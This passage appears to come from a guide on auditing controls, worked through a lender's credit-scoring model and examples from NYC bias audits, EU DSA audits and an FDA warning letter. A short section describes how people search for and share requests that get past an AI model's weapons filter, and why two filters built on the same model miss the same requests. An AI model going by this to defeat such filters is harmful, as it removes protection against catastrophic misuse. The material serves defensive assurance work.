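The gap was between about two and four months, depending on the exact dates. The months alone don't show which control failed. If OpenAI discovered the breach in June, its detection may have worked well, but it took far too long to inform the government. If it discovered the breach only in September, it may have reported it promptly after months of failed detection. An auditor would need at least five times from the incident record:

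- when the breach began;
- when the software first raised an alert, if it did;
- when a person recognised the breach;
- when somebody stopped it;
- when the company told the people or organisations affected.

The auditor should compare these times with records from outside the company. The portal's access log could help establish when the breach began, and the government's copy of the notification would show when it arrived. It is harder to check when the company recognized the breach, because the evidence is usually the company's own messages and its staff's memories.

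That time will matter legally in the EU. The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A company that recorded the identification a week late could make a late report look immediate. The lender's auditor should look for earlier signs that staff knew, such as an alert that somebody opened and closed as a false alarm a few days before the recorded date.

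## How do auditors test a control from its records?

To find out whether the lender's staff reviewed every flagged application last year, an auditor follows six steps, which change little from one control to another:

1. Define the control and what counts as a deviation.
2. Get a list of every occasion on which the control should have operated (the population).
3. Check that the list is complete.
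4. Choose which occasions to test.
5. Inspect the records of those occasions, or carry out the control again.
6. Work out what any deviations mean, and reach a conclusion.

A mistake in the first three steps can make the rest worthless, however carefully the auditor reads the reviews.

### Defining a deviation

Auditors of US federal agencies use the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress. The manual tells auditors to define a deviation as a failure to follow the control. Its example for payments is "invoice not approved and initialed by authorized individual".

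For the lender's human reviews, a deviation is a flagged application that the lender answered before an authorised reviewer had recorded a decision. Under this definition, an application is a deviation if it was reviewed an hour after the refusal email, or only by somebody without authority. The definition doesn't cover timely, authorised reviews that reached the wrong decision, so the auditor needs a separate definition and test for the quality of reviews.

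The auditor should write the definition before looking at any records. Otherwise, when a review turns out to be 20 minutes late, the auditor has to decide whether that matters while the head of the review team argues that it doesn't.

Some sampled items don't need the control. If an applicant withdrew before the lender answered, nobody had to review the application, so the auditor picks another one. GAO gives the example of a voided cheque in a sample of payments.

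For the risk officer's approvals, a deviation is a release that went live before the officer approved that exact version. The auditor also has to define a release. Last year the lender put four new versions into use and changed the settings of live versions five times, for example by raising the cut-off in May. Its policy requires approval for both kinds of change, so the auditor counts nine releases.

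### Checking that the population is complete

The quickest way for an auditor to get a list of releases is to ask the release manager, who in this example sends one with eight entries. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, an auditor who uses this list must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and must consider whether the list is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

This requirement would make sense even if everyone were honest. People usually compile such lists from the same records that the auditor wants to test, so an occasion that left no record is missing from both. Suppose staff missed 300 of the 6,000 reviews. If the review team exports its list from the review software, the list will have 5,700 applications, all of them reviewed. No sample from that list, however large, could reveal a missed review.

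The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, also says that an auditor can't find items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded ones. The sample has to come from a source that includes the omitted items. At the lender, that source is the live log, where the scoring software records each flag before any reviewer sees the application. The auditor can check the live log by applying the flagging rule to all 60,000 applications. If the rule produces 6,150 flags and the log contains 6,000, 150 applications never reached the reviewers.

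For the releases, the auditor compares the approvals in the release software with the deployment log on the scoring servers, which records every change to the live model or its settings.

| Release | Approved | Went live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March version | 14 March, 10:42 | 14 March, 16:00 | Approved in time |
| Higher cut-off | 20 May, 09:15 | 17 May, 18:20 | Approved too late |
| September version | 9 September, 11:30 | Never | Approved but not released |
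| Seven other releases | Yes | Yes | Approved in time |

The auditor first takes each release in the deployment log and looks for its approval. All nine releases have one, but the approval for the higher cut-off came nearly three days late. That release was also missing from the manager's list, because the manager considered the cut-off a setting rather than a release.

The auditor then traces the approvals to the deployment log. There are ten approvals but only nine releases, because the developers found a fault in the September version and withdrew it. The withdrawal isn't a deviation, but an approval with no release could also mean that the deployment log is incomplete, so the auditor checks that no applicant's score carries the September version's identifier. The 60,000 scores should contain ten different identifiers, one for the version that was live on 1 January and one for each of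 the nine releases. An eleventh would mean that a release was missing from the deployment log.

GAO's auditors also choose which direction to trace records based on the problem they are looking for. To check that recorded expenses are genuine, they start from the ledger and look for the invoices. To check that no revenue is missing, they start from a record such as a shipping log and trace each shipment to the ledger.

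*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade the independence of audits of AI agents, and calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". That is a fair description of a test based on the release manager's list, but it is too harsh if the auditor has checked the logs against another source.

### How many items to test

Nine releases are few enough to test in full, though auditors often test fewer. GAO suggests testing two items for a control that operates four times a year and two to four for a monthly one, alongside other evidence. HUD's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), the US housing department's guidance for auditors, suggests fewer than five items when the population is under 20. But an auditor who picked two of the nine releases at random would miss the late approval 78% of the time, and reading the other seven approvals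 takes little extra work.

Tracing 6,000 reviews by hand would take too long, so the auditor tests a random sample. Its size depends on the tolerable deviation rate, the highest rate at which the auditor would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it. A rate of 10% or more may be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely on it less or has other evidence.

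If staff missed exactly 5% of reviews, each randomly chosen application would have a 95% chance of having been reviewed. The chance that two would both have been reviewed is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance for 45 is:

0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10

If 5% of applications lacked a review, a sample of 45 would contain no deviations only about one time in ten, and a higher deviation rate would make a clean sample even less likely. So if the auditor tests 45 applications and all have reviews, the auditor can be 90% confident that the deviation rate is no more than 5%. The auditor finds the smallest sample that gives this confidence by solving 0.95ⁿ = 0.10, which gives n = ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9, and rounding up to 45.

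Higher confidence requires a larger sample. For a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and no expected deviations, GAO samples 32 items for 80% confidence and 58 for 95%. It generally chooses 90% for tests of controls because auditors also learn about the controls in other ways, such as walkthroughs.

The size of the population makes little difference to how informative a sample is. A sample of 45 is almost as informative about 600,000 reviews as about 6,000, because the calculation depends on the share of missed reviews, not their number. GAO's tables assume a population of more than 5,000 items, but GAO notes that a smaller population generally has little effect unless the sample is more than a tenth of it.

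The 2026 edition of the manual gives these figures for 90% confidence:

| Items tested | Deviations allowed at a 5% tolerable rate | Deviations allowed at a 10% tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
| 158 | 4 | 10 |

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) has the same figures, plus a row for 209 items that was later removed. Auditors choose the sample size from the 5% column. They use the 10% column only if the control fails at 5%, to decide whether they can still rely on it to a lesser degree.

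The calculation for the later rows adds the chances of each acceptable number of deviations. With 78 items and a true rate of 5%, the chance of finding at most one deviation is 0.95⁷⁸ + 78 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷⁷, or about 9%.

A sample of 45 takes the least work to test, but controls that are good enough often fail. If staff missed only 2% of reviews, the sample would have a 60% chance of including at least one missed review, which would fail the control. With 158 items and four deviations allowed, the same control would pass about 79% of the time. An auditor who expects a few deviations should therefore start with a larger sample.

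Every application flagged during the year must have a chance of selection. The simplest method is to number all 6,000 and have software draw 45 random numbers. According to GAO, taking files from a drawer is valid only if the auditor has established that the drawer contains the whole population. The auditor can also deliberately pick suspicious cases, such as the applications flagged on the day of a software failure. These are often worth testing, but under PCAOB rules, the auditor can't project the results to the rest of the population.

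### Inspecting the sample

For each of the 45 applications, the auditor compares the flag, the review and the lender's answer. The review must come before the answer, and the reviewer must have been on the list of authorised staff that day. In 43 cases, the records meet both requirements, and the other two have no review on record.

The head of the review team says that staff reviewed both applications and that the software lost the forms. This is possible, so the auditor checks whether anyone opened the applicants' files before the lender answered. Nobody did, so the auditor records two deviations.

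If the file-access records had also been missing, both cases would normally still count as deviations. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who can't test an item by the planned method or a suitable alternative should ordinarily treat it as a deviation and consider why the evidence is missing. This applies even if staff did the work and lost the paperwork, because otherwise a company could improve its results by losing records.

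The 43 recorded reviews took place, but some may have been done poorly. To check, the auditor can have a credit specialist reperform them without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Two competent people can disagree about a borderline applicant, so a different decision isn't always a deviation. An arithmetic mistake is more likely to count as one.

### What two missing reviews out of 45 mean

Two missed reviews in a sample of 45 is a rate of 4.4%. The control fails even though this is below the tolerable rate of 5%, because 4.4% is only the best estimate of the true rate, which could easily be higher if the sample happened to contain few of the missed reviews.

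The auditor therefore calculates an upper limit, which is the deviation rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of finding two deviations or fewer. This means solving the following equation for p:

(1 − p)⁴⁵ + 45p(1 − p)⁴⁴ + 990p²(1 − p)⁴³ = 0.10

The three terms are the chances of finding zero, one and two deviations. (There are 990 ways to choose two applications from 45.) The answer is about 11.4%, more than twice the tolerable rate.

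| Missing reviews in a sample of 45 | Best estimate | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Missed reviews in 6,000 at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | About 300 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 8.4% | About 500 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 11.4% | About 680 |

Even if the sample had shown no deviations, about 300 reviews could have been missed. With one deviation, the auditor could still have relied on the control to some extent, because the upper limit on the deviation rate would have been below 10%. With two, the control fails at 10% as well, and an auditor following GAO's manual would conclude that it was not operating effectively.

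The head of the review team may suggest testing more applications, hoping to find no more deviations. GAO warns auditors not to extend a sample and then judge it by the same table, because this gives the control a second chance to pass. If staff missed 5% of reviews, a sample of 45 would pass about 10% of the time. Extending the sample to 78 whenever the first 45 contained one deviation would raise that to about 14%. An auditor who wants the option of a second stage has to include it in the original plan.

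The auditor should look for a cause instead. Both missing reviews date from August. GAO describes a similar case, in which a control lapses for one month because of staff turnover and the auditor may still rely on it for the other eleven. Here the auditor needs more evidence before concluding that the problem was confined to August, because two deviations would fall in the same month by chance about one time in twelve. If four of the 45 applications were from August, the auditor has also tested only 41 from the rest of the year. A sample of 41 with no deviations gives an upper limit of 5.5% on the deviation rate, so even the other eleven months would narrowly fail at 5%.

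### Testing every item with software

Because flags and reviews share application numbers, software can compare all 6,000 flags with the review log. It finds 348 applications (5.8%) with no review before the lender's answer. Of these, 310 were among the 500 flagged in August, when two reviewers left and nobody reassigned their work. In the other eleven months, staff missed 38 of 5,500 reviews (0.7%). The control therefore failed badly in August and worked well for the rest of the year, which auditors could only suspect from the sample.

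The PCAOB lets auditors test a whole population where they can automate the test effectively. It recently amended its standards because technology now lets auditors test whole populations much more often. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, and the PCAOB wants them to reduce the risk that auditors who use this technology give an opinion without enough evidence. A thorough analysis can still rest on bad data, so the PCAOB says that auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information should include its general IT controls and automated controls where relevant.

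Testing every item removes sampling uncertainty, but not other kinds. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss an error because the test was unsuitable or the auditor didn't recognise it. At the lender, the software confirmed that 5,652 reviews took place in time, but it could not check whether the reviewers had read the applications.

The auditor could have a language model read all 5,652 sets of review notes and flag the careless ones. This might work well, but *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that two agents built on the same underlying model provide only one opinion when they confirm each other. If the lender's staff used that model to write their notes, the auditor's copy may well fail to flag the careless ones. A specialist should also reperform some of the reviews whose notes the model did not flag.

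### When one test is enough

The auditor can test the lender's release block once for each situation instead of taking a sample of 45. A conventional program should respond to a given situation the same way every time, as long as neither it nor anything it depends on changes. In a copy of the system, the auditor tries to release a version with no approval, one whose approval has expired and one whose approval is for a different version, and checks that a properly approved version goes through. Through benchmarking, the auditor can rely on these results in later years if the block hasn't changed.

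The data a program depends on has to stay the same too, not just its code. In the PCAOB's example, a program that calculates interest depends on a table of interest rates, and a wrong rate would produce wrong interest even if the code were correct. The lender's block likewise depends on its list of approved versions.

Somebody set the higher cut-off in May directly in the scoring database, without using the release software. The block worked as designed, but it did not cover settings. An auditor who tested only the block would have missed this change, which is another reason to compare the approvals with the deployment log.

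An unchanged control can also stop working because something around it has changed. The PCAOB describes a control that works only if a file contains no negative amounts. The lender's flag for missing data might fail in a similar way. If it looks for blank fields and a new data supplier sends zeros instead, applications with missing data will no longer reach the reviewers. Auditors therefore need a new baseline from time to time, even when nobody has altered the program.

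#### Retrained models and silent updates

According to the PCAOB, this approach suits stable programs that the auditor can clearly identify and that have a reliable record of when the company last built them. An AI model can be stable in this sense until somebody retrains it. Retraining may leave the model's name and the surrounding code unchanged while replacing the numbers that determine its output.

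Suppose the lender refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 20% and flags anyone within three percentage points of that cut-off for review. In January, the model gives an applicant an 18% risk, so the application is flagged. After retraining, the model gives an identical applicant a 12% risk, and the application goes through without a review. The flagging rule hasn't changed, but January's test is no longer evidence that it sends the right applications to reviewers, so the auditor needs a new baseline for each version of the model.

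Benchmarking is harder to justify for an AI model that the customer uses over the internet. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer can't modify, because changes are unlikely. The customer can't modify the AI model either, but the supplier can replace it overnight and keep the same name.

Under the PCAOB's guidance on outside service providers, if significant time has passed since the supplier's own audit, the auditor should ask whether management knows of any changes, such as ones the supplier announced or differences in the data it sends. This helps only a little, because management can't report a change that the supplier kept quiet and nobody noticed. A contract that fixes the model version gives better protection, as do weekly test applications. Without either, a test in January provides little evidence about other months.

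### Covering the whole year

To reach a conclusion about a whole year, auditors need evidence covering all of it, but they rarely want to leave all their work until the year ends. GAO lets them do most of their testing on the first nine or ten months and then update the results for the rest of the year.

Auditors can also draw one sample for the whole year before it ends. Suppose the auditor starts in October, when the lender has flagged 4,500 applications and expects to flag another 1,500. The auditor assumes 1,700 instead, because an estimate that was too low would leave the last applications of December with no chance of selection. The auditor then numbers the applications from 1 to 6,200 and draws the sample. Sampled applications numbered up to 4,500 can be tested immediately, and the others have to wait until January. If the lender flags only 6,000, the auditor replaces any sampled number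 above that.

If the auditor sampled only the first nine months, the amount of extra work depends on the control's risk, the earlier results, the length of the remaining period and any changes since. In low-risk cases, the PCAOB accepts that asking staff whether anything has changed might be enough. Asking wouldn't be enough for the lender's human reviews, which failed in August. If the lender also released a new version in November, the auditor would have to test the automated flagging again.

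This becomes difficult for companies that change their models often. Gomez and colleagues cite one major release roughly every 110 days for the most advanced AI models, so an annual audit would have to cover about three releases. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) argues that traditional audits are well suited to periodic reassessment and sign-off. But repeating one after every change to a model or policy would not give a timely verdict on each release. As a practical compromise, software can check the evidence at every release, while the auditor tests that software and confirms that no release bypassed it.

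### From a deviation to a finding

Auditors tolerate some deviations because people make mistakes and a control can be useful without being perfect. Most deviations do no harm. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that was proper even though it had no recorded approval. At the lender, a missed review harms an applicant only if the model is wrong about that application. If the model is wrong about 1% of flagged applications, 300 missed reviews would let through about three mistakes. The number could be higher if staff under pressure skipped the most complicated files, where the model probably makes most of its errors.

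This tolerance applies to the auditor's reliance on a control, not to legal duties. HUD's guidance requires auditors to report every exception they find, because even one indicates non-compliance with housing programme rules. If the law required the lender to review every flagged application, each of the 348 missed reviews would be a breach.

When deviations show that a control is deficient, the auditor has to judge how serious the deficiency is. The PCAOB bases this on how likely the control is to miss an error and how large that error could be, not on whether one has occurred. The higher cut-off was live for about 63 hours before the risk officer approved it, during which the model would have scored about 430 applications. The officer approved the cut-off unchanged, so releasing it early probably did no harm. The deficiency could still be serious, because the next person to bypass the release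 software might type 2% instead of 20%.

Another control can make a deficiency less serious if it is precise enough. The lender's alert for unusually high refusals would probably catch a cut-off of 2% within hours, but it wouldn't catch one that wrongly refused an extra 2% of applicants. Deficiencies can also be worse in combination. If the wrong cut-off had gone live in August, reviewers would have been missing when the lender most needed them.

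GAO says a finding can include the condition, the criteria, the cause, the possible effect and a recommendation. The lender's auditor reports two findings.

| Element | Missed reviews | Late approval |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Staff missed 348 of 6,000 reviews, including 310 in August | The cut-off changed on 17 May, and the risk officer approved it on 20 May |
| Criteria | A review before every answer to a flagged applicant | Approval before every release |
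| Cause | Two reviewers left and nobody reassigned their work | Staff can change settings without using the release software |
| Possible effect | Three or four wrong answers, or more if staff skipped difficult cases | About 430 applications scored with an unapproved cut-off |
| Recommendation | Block the answer until a reviewer has recorded a decision | Extend the release block to settings |

A sample finding from Gomez and colleagues also includes management's response and names an owner. The next auditor can use these to see who promised to do what, then check whether they did it.

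The auditor concludes that the human reviews did not operate effectively throughout the year, although they did in every month except August. For approvals, the auditor attributes the one deviation in nine to a gap in the control's design. The risk officer approved all four new versions in time, but one of the five changes to settings went live without approval. The gap will remain until the lender closes it, even if next year's changes all happen to get approval in time.

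### When one failure is too many

A tolerable rate of 5% makes sense when each deviation does limited damage, but much less sense for a filter meant to stop an AI model from helping someone build a biological weapon. If the filter faced 2,000 such requests and missed 1% of them, the model could answer 20, and one answer might be enough for a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues give zero tolerance for assistance with such weapons as an example of a limit that a developer might set. A single failure would breach that limit, however low the failure rate.

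Sampling also can't show that a failure rate is close to zero. In the standard tables for auditors, reprinted by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, even a sample of 500 items with no deviations leaves an upper limit of 0.6% on the deviation rate at 95% confidence. For very low rates, the number of failure-free tests needed for 90% confidence is about 2.3 divided by the rate. Showing that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 requests would therefore take about 230,000 tests with no failures.

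Even those tests would be reassuring only if future requests resembled the tested ones. People who want to get past a filter search for a request that works, and they can then reuse it and share it. A deviation rate from ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how the control performs when somebody is trying to make it fail.

The PCAOB's sampling standard says that if the consequences of a wrong conclusion don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the only alternative is to examine everything. An auditor can do that for nine past releases, but not for requests that users haven't sent yet. The auditor should therefore put more weight on the design of a control like the weapons filter. Skilled testers should try to defeat the control, and the auditor should find out how quickly staff would notice a failure and whether they could stop it in time.

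A second filter can also help. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one dangerous request in 10,000. But if both use the same underlying model, they may miss many of the same requests, and the second filter will add little protection. The auditor can test this by sending the second filter the dangerous requests that got past the first.

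The possible damage also matters at the lender, though on a much smaller scale. A missed review affects one applicant, while a bad version could affect about 15,000 before the next release replaces it, so the auditor should worry more about the single late approval than about the 38 reviews that staff missed outside August.

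## What was found when outsiders checked these records?

The lender's auditor could count missed reviews because the scoring software had logged every flag. Outsiders who check real organisations often have no such list, so they can't always tell whether a missing record means a control failed. This is the main difficulty with the evidence on New York City's hiring-software law.

### Bias audits in New York City

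New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. An employer may use one only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, lists these conditions on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

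The audit resembles the lender's fairness test, except that the auditor compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, according to AI Audits USA, a website about such audits. If a tool selects 30% of white men and 21% of Black women, the ratio is 0.70, below the common warning level of 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

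In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these records at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show that the 95% of employers without a posted report were breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their software. Among employers that needed to post a report, the share that did could be anywhere from 4.6% (if all 391 used a covered tool) to 100% (if only the 18 that posted reports used one).

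The discretion comes mainly from the definition of a covered tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists among its elements that the tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool meets this condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks 2,000 applicants by software can say that recruiters treat the ranking as one factor among several, and an outsider reading the job advertisement cannot check that claim.

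| Possible reason for a missing report | Breach? | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No | Software contracts and payments |
| Recruiters give the tool's score less weight than other criteria | Probably not | How often recruiters depart from the ranking |
| The employer stopped using the tool after a poor audit | Not for the period afterwards | The tool's usage log |
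| The report was online, but the students missed it | Perhaps not | A dated copy of the web page |
| The employer uses a covered tool that nobody has audited | Yes | A usage log, with no audit to match |

All but one of these records are kept inside the company. The missing notices are slightly more informative than the missing reports, because at least five employers had posted an audit report without a notice that the students could find. An employer that publishes an audit has probably concluded that the law covers it.

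Whatever the rate of breaches, the law doesn't seem to help applicants much. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes that applicants can't realistically be expected to find the required documents, let alone use them.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation and inadequate reviews of bias audits among the audit's findings. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

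In the most telling check, the Comptroller's team repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had flagged one compliance problem, while the team identified at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, AI Audits USA reports. The instances are only "potential" because the team shared DCWP's uncertainty about which tools the law covers. One company may also account for several instances, so the result doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 were in breach. But the gap is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. It is good evidence that DCWP's reviews were missing problems, but weaker evidence of how many employers break the law.

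DCWP also had trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An agency that starts from posted audits will check the employers who tried to comply and miss those who posted nothing, which is the population problem again.

Better complaint handling would help only a little, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. DCWP would do better to ask companies that sell hiring software who their New York customers are, if it has the power to do so. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP agreed to adopt most of them.

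### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

Auditors have far more access under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. The audits cover all of these companies' main duties under the Act, including those on the algorithms that recommend posts and the automated systems that remove them.

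The law provides for three opinions, "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative", and auditors must recommend improvements with either of the last two (Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text). Auditors can decline to give an opinion if they lack evidence.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, counted the conclusions in each report. These seven services show how much they varied:

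| Service | Complied | Partly complied | Did not comply | No verdict because of an EU investigation | No verdict for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple App Store | 77 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Zalando | 64 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| AliExpress | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |

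Zornetta's figures add up to 1,305 applicable obligations across all 19 services. Auditors gave no verdict on 110 of them (8%), about half because of investigations and half because of a lack of evidence. Of the rest, services complied fully with 89% and failed outright on 3%.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives a much less favourable count of the first round, with 72% positive opinions and 11% negative ones. The reports divide up the obligations differently and some use extra categories, so the totals depend partly on how the reader groups them. Small differences between services or years therefore don't mean much.

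KPMG reports that outcomes improved in the second round, with 79% of opinions on individual obligations positive and 6% negative. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits lead to improvement. Even so, 19 of the 23 services it analyzed received a negative overall opinion. Both results can be true because, at a 6% failure rate, a service with 60 obligations would fail three or four of them. Services most often failed the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to challenge those decisions, with negative opinions in 43% of the reports.

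#### Missing data

Some platforms couldn't show auditors how they had produced the figures they published. According to Zornetta, LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its transparency reports, and these systems were too complex for its auditor, Deloitte, to design another test. Deloitte therefore gave no opinion on the reports' accuracy. At Booking.com, Deloitte couldn't rely on the controls because the company's documentation was deficient, but it still found that one report gave the wrong number of government orders about unsafe or illegal products.

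At Zalando, an online fashion shop, the auditors applied the company's own method to its internal data and got different numbers from the ones it had published. This simple reperformance let them reach a much firmer conclusion than they did on the 18 obligations where they couldn't give a verdict.

When auditors couldn't rely on a platform's controls, they often tested outcomes instead, for instance a sample of moderation decisions. KPMG found the same shift in the second round. At Zalando, the controls were never good enough to support an opinion by themselves. A positive opinion based on outcomes doesn't show that any control operated, though the opinion may be correct, and next year's outcomes could be worse.

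#### Missing criteria

Other gaps concerned legal interpretation more than data. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports to see how auditors interpreted the law's vaguer terms. In its audit of Facebook, the accountancy firm EY mostly copied the legal text as its criterion and added Meta's own definition if there was one. EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation.

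For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook first suspends people after seven infringements in a year, blocking them for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. EY reported the threshold but didn't assess whether it was strict enough, so the audit could show at most that Facebook had followed its own definition. The lender that sets its accuracy threshold at 0.55 raises the same problem.

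Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. EY did compare the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender system with YouTube's public description of it. This is useful for checking whether the description is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the system promotes harmful videos.

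Platforms must also assess risks to society, such as those to elections and public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits of this duty and found that auditors mostly checked procedures and paperwork. The law requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do one, but they didn't identify any launch that should have had one, which would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

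The auditors had some excuse, because the Act is new and the Commission had given them no benchmarks. They were also supposed to provide reasonable assurance, which is hard without a defined standard. But an auditor can propose a criterion and explain it. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language. This gives critics a specific test to dispute, which a sentence copied from the law does not.

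#### Auditors who stepped back, and one that X replaced

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the European Commission was investigating the company's compliance with them, and KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. Both firms argued that the Commission might have significant evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that both firms belong to had recommended this approach. Holznagel sees no legal basis for it, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. The auditors withheld judgement on the duties where an outside check would have been most useful, although this is better than giving a positive opinion without evidence.

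FTI did audit the duties under investigation at X, and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks to society. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired a different auditor, BDO. BDO followed the industry group's approach and gave no conclusion on matters under investigation. KPMG found only positive opinions on individual obligations for X in the second round, some with comments.

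X may have fixed some of its nine failures between the two audits, but a new auditor that withholds judgement on the most disputed duties would produce much the same change in results. There can be good reasons to change auditors, and some EU rules on other audits require it. FTI wasn't infallible either. It found that X met its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission's preliminary view was that it didn't.

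The third round is now appearing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives Pornhub as its main example of an auditor disagreeing with its client. The company again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but the company didn't change its policy.

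The new reports also contain more about generative AI. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. Without an estimate of the total, the figure can't show how often the labelling worked.

### Fabricated and empty evidence

So far, the records were missing, incomplete or wrong. A full set of records for work that nobody did is a harder case for an auditor.

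*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), an anonymous article published in March 2026, alleges that the compliance company Delve faked compliance and falsely convinced hundreds of customers that they met the required standards. It also accuses Delve of lying when confronted, so the company evidently disputed the charge. The article is an accusation rather than a finding, and it should not affect anyone's view of a particular customer's controls.

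An auditor could test such an accusation one customer at a time. If a customer's records include minutes of a security meeting on 3 May, the people listed should have the meeting in their calendars, and the minutes' file history should show that someone created them around that date. Identical test results in many customers' records would be much harder to explain than identical wording, which could come from a template.

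Auditors can fabricate evidence too. Albert reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA. An outside auditor's signature may therefore need checking, like any other record.

#### The FDA's letter to Purolea

In the best-documented case, the evidence was empty rather than fabricated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent it a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

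Purolea had told the inspectors that it used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and "master production or control records". A master production record is closer to a policy than a record, because it contains the approved instructions for making a drug. A separate batch record shows what staff did each time they made it. All the AI-written documents the FDA lists therefore describe what should happen.

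The FDA found that Purolea had failed to review these documents for accuracy and compliance. It also found little behind them:

- Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes.
- Its quality staff did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.
- It relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable.
- It had not shown, before selling the drugs, that its manufacturing process worked consistently.

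When inspectors raised the last of these failures, the company said it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent never mentioned it. The inspectors also saw insects and filth in the building, which no written procedure would have shown.

The FDA didn't accuse Purolea of inventing test results, and many of the failures could have happened without AI. A small company could also have copied its procedures from the internet. But AI makes it easy to produce a complete, professional set of policies, so having one is now even weaker evidence that a company understands its own controls. The FDA did not ban using AI to write these documents, but if Purolea resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any that an AI agent produces. An auditor could test that review by asking the reviewer to explain why a specification is right, as with the lender's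 risk officer.

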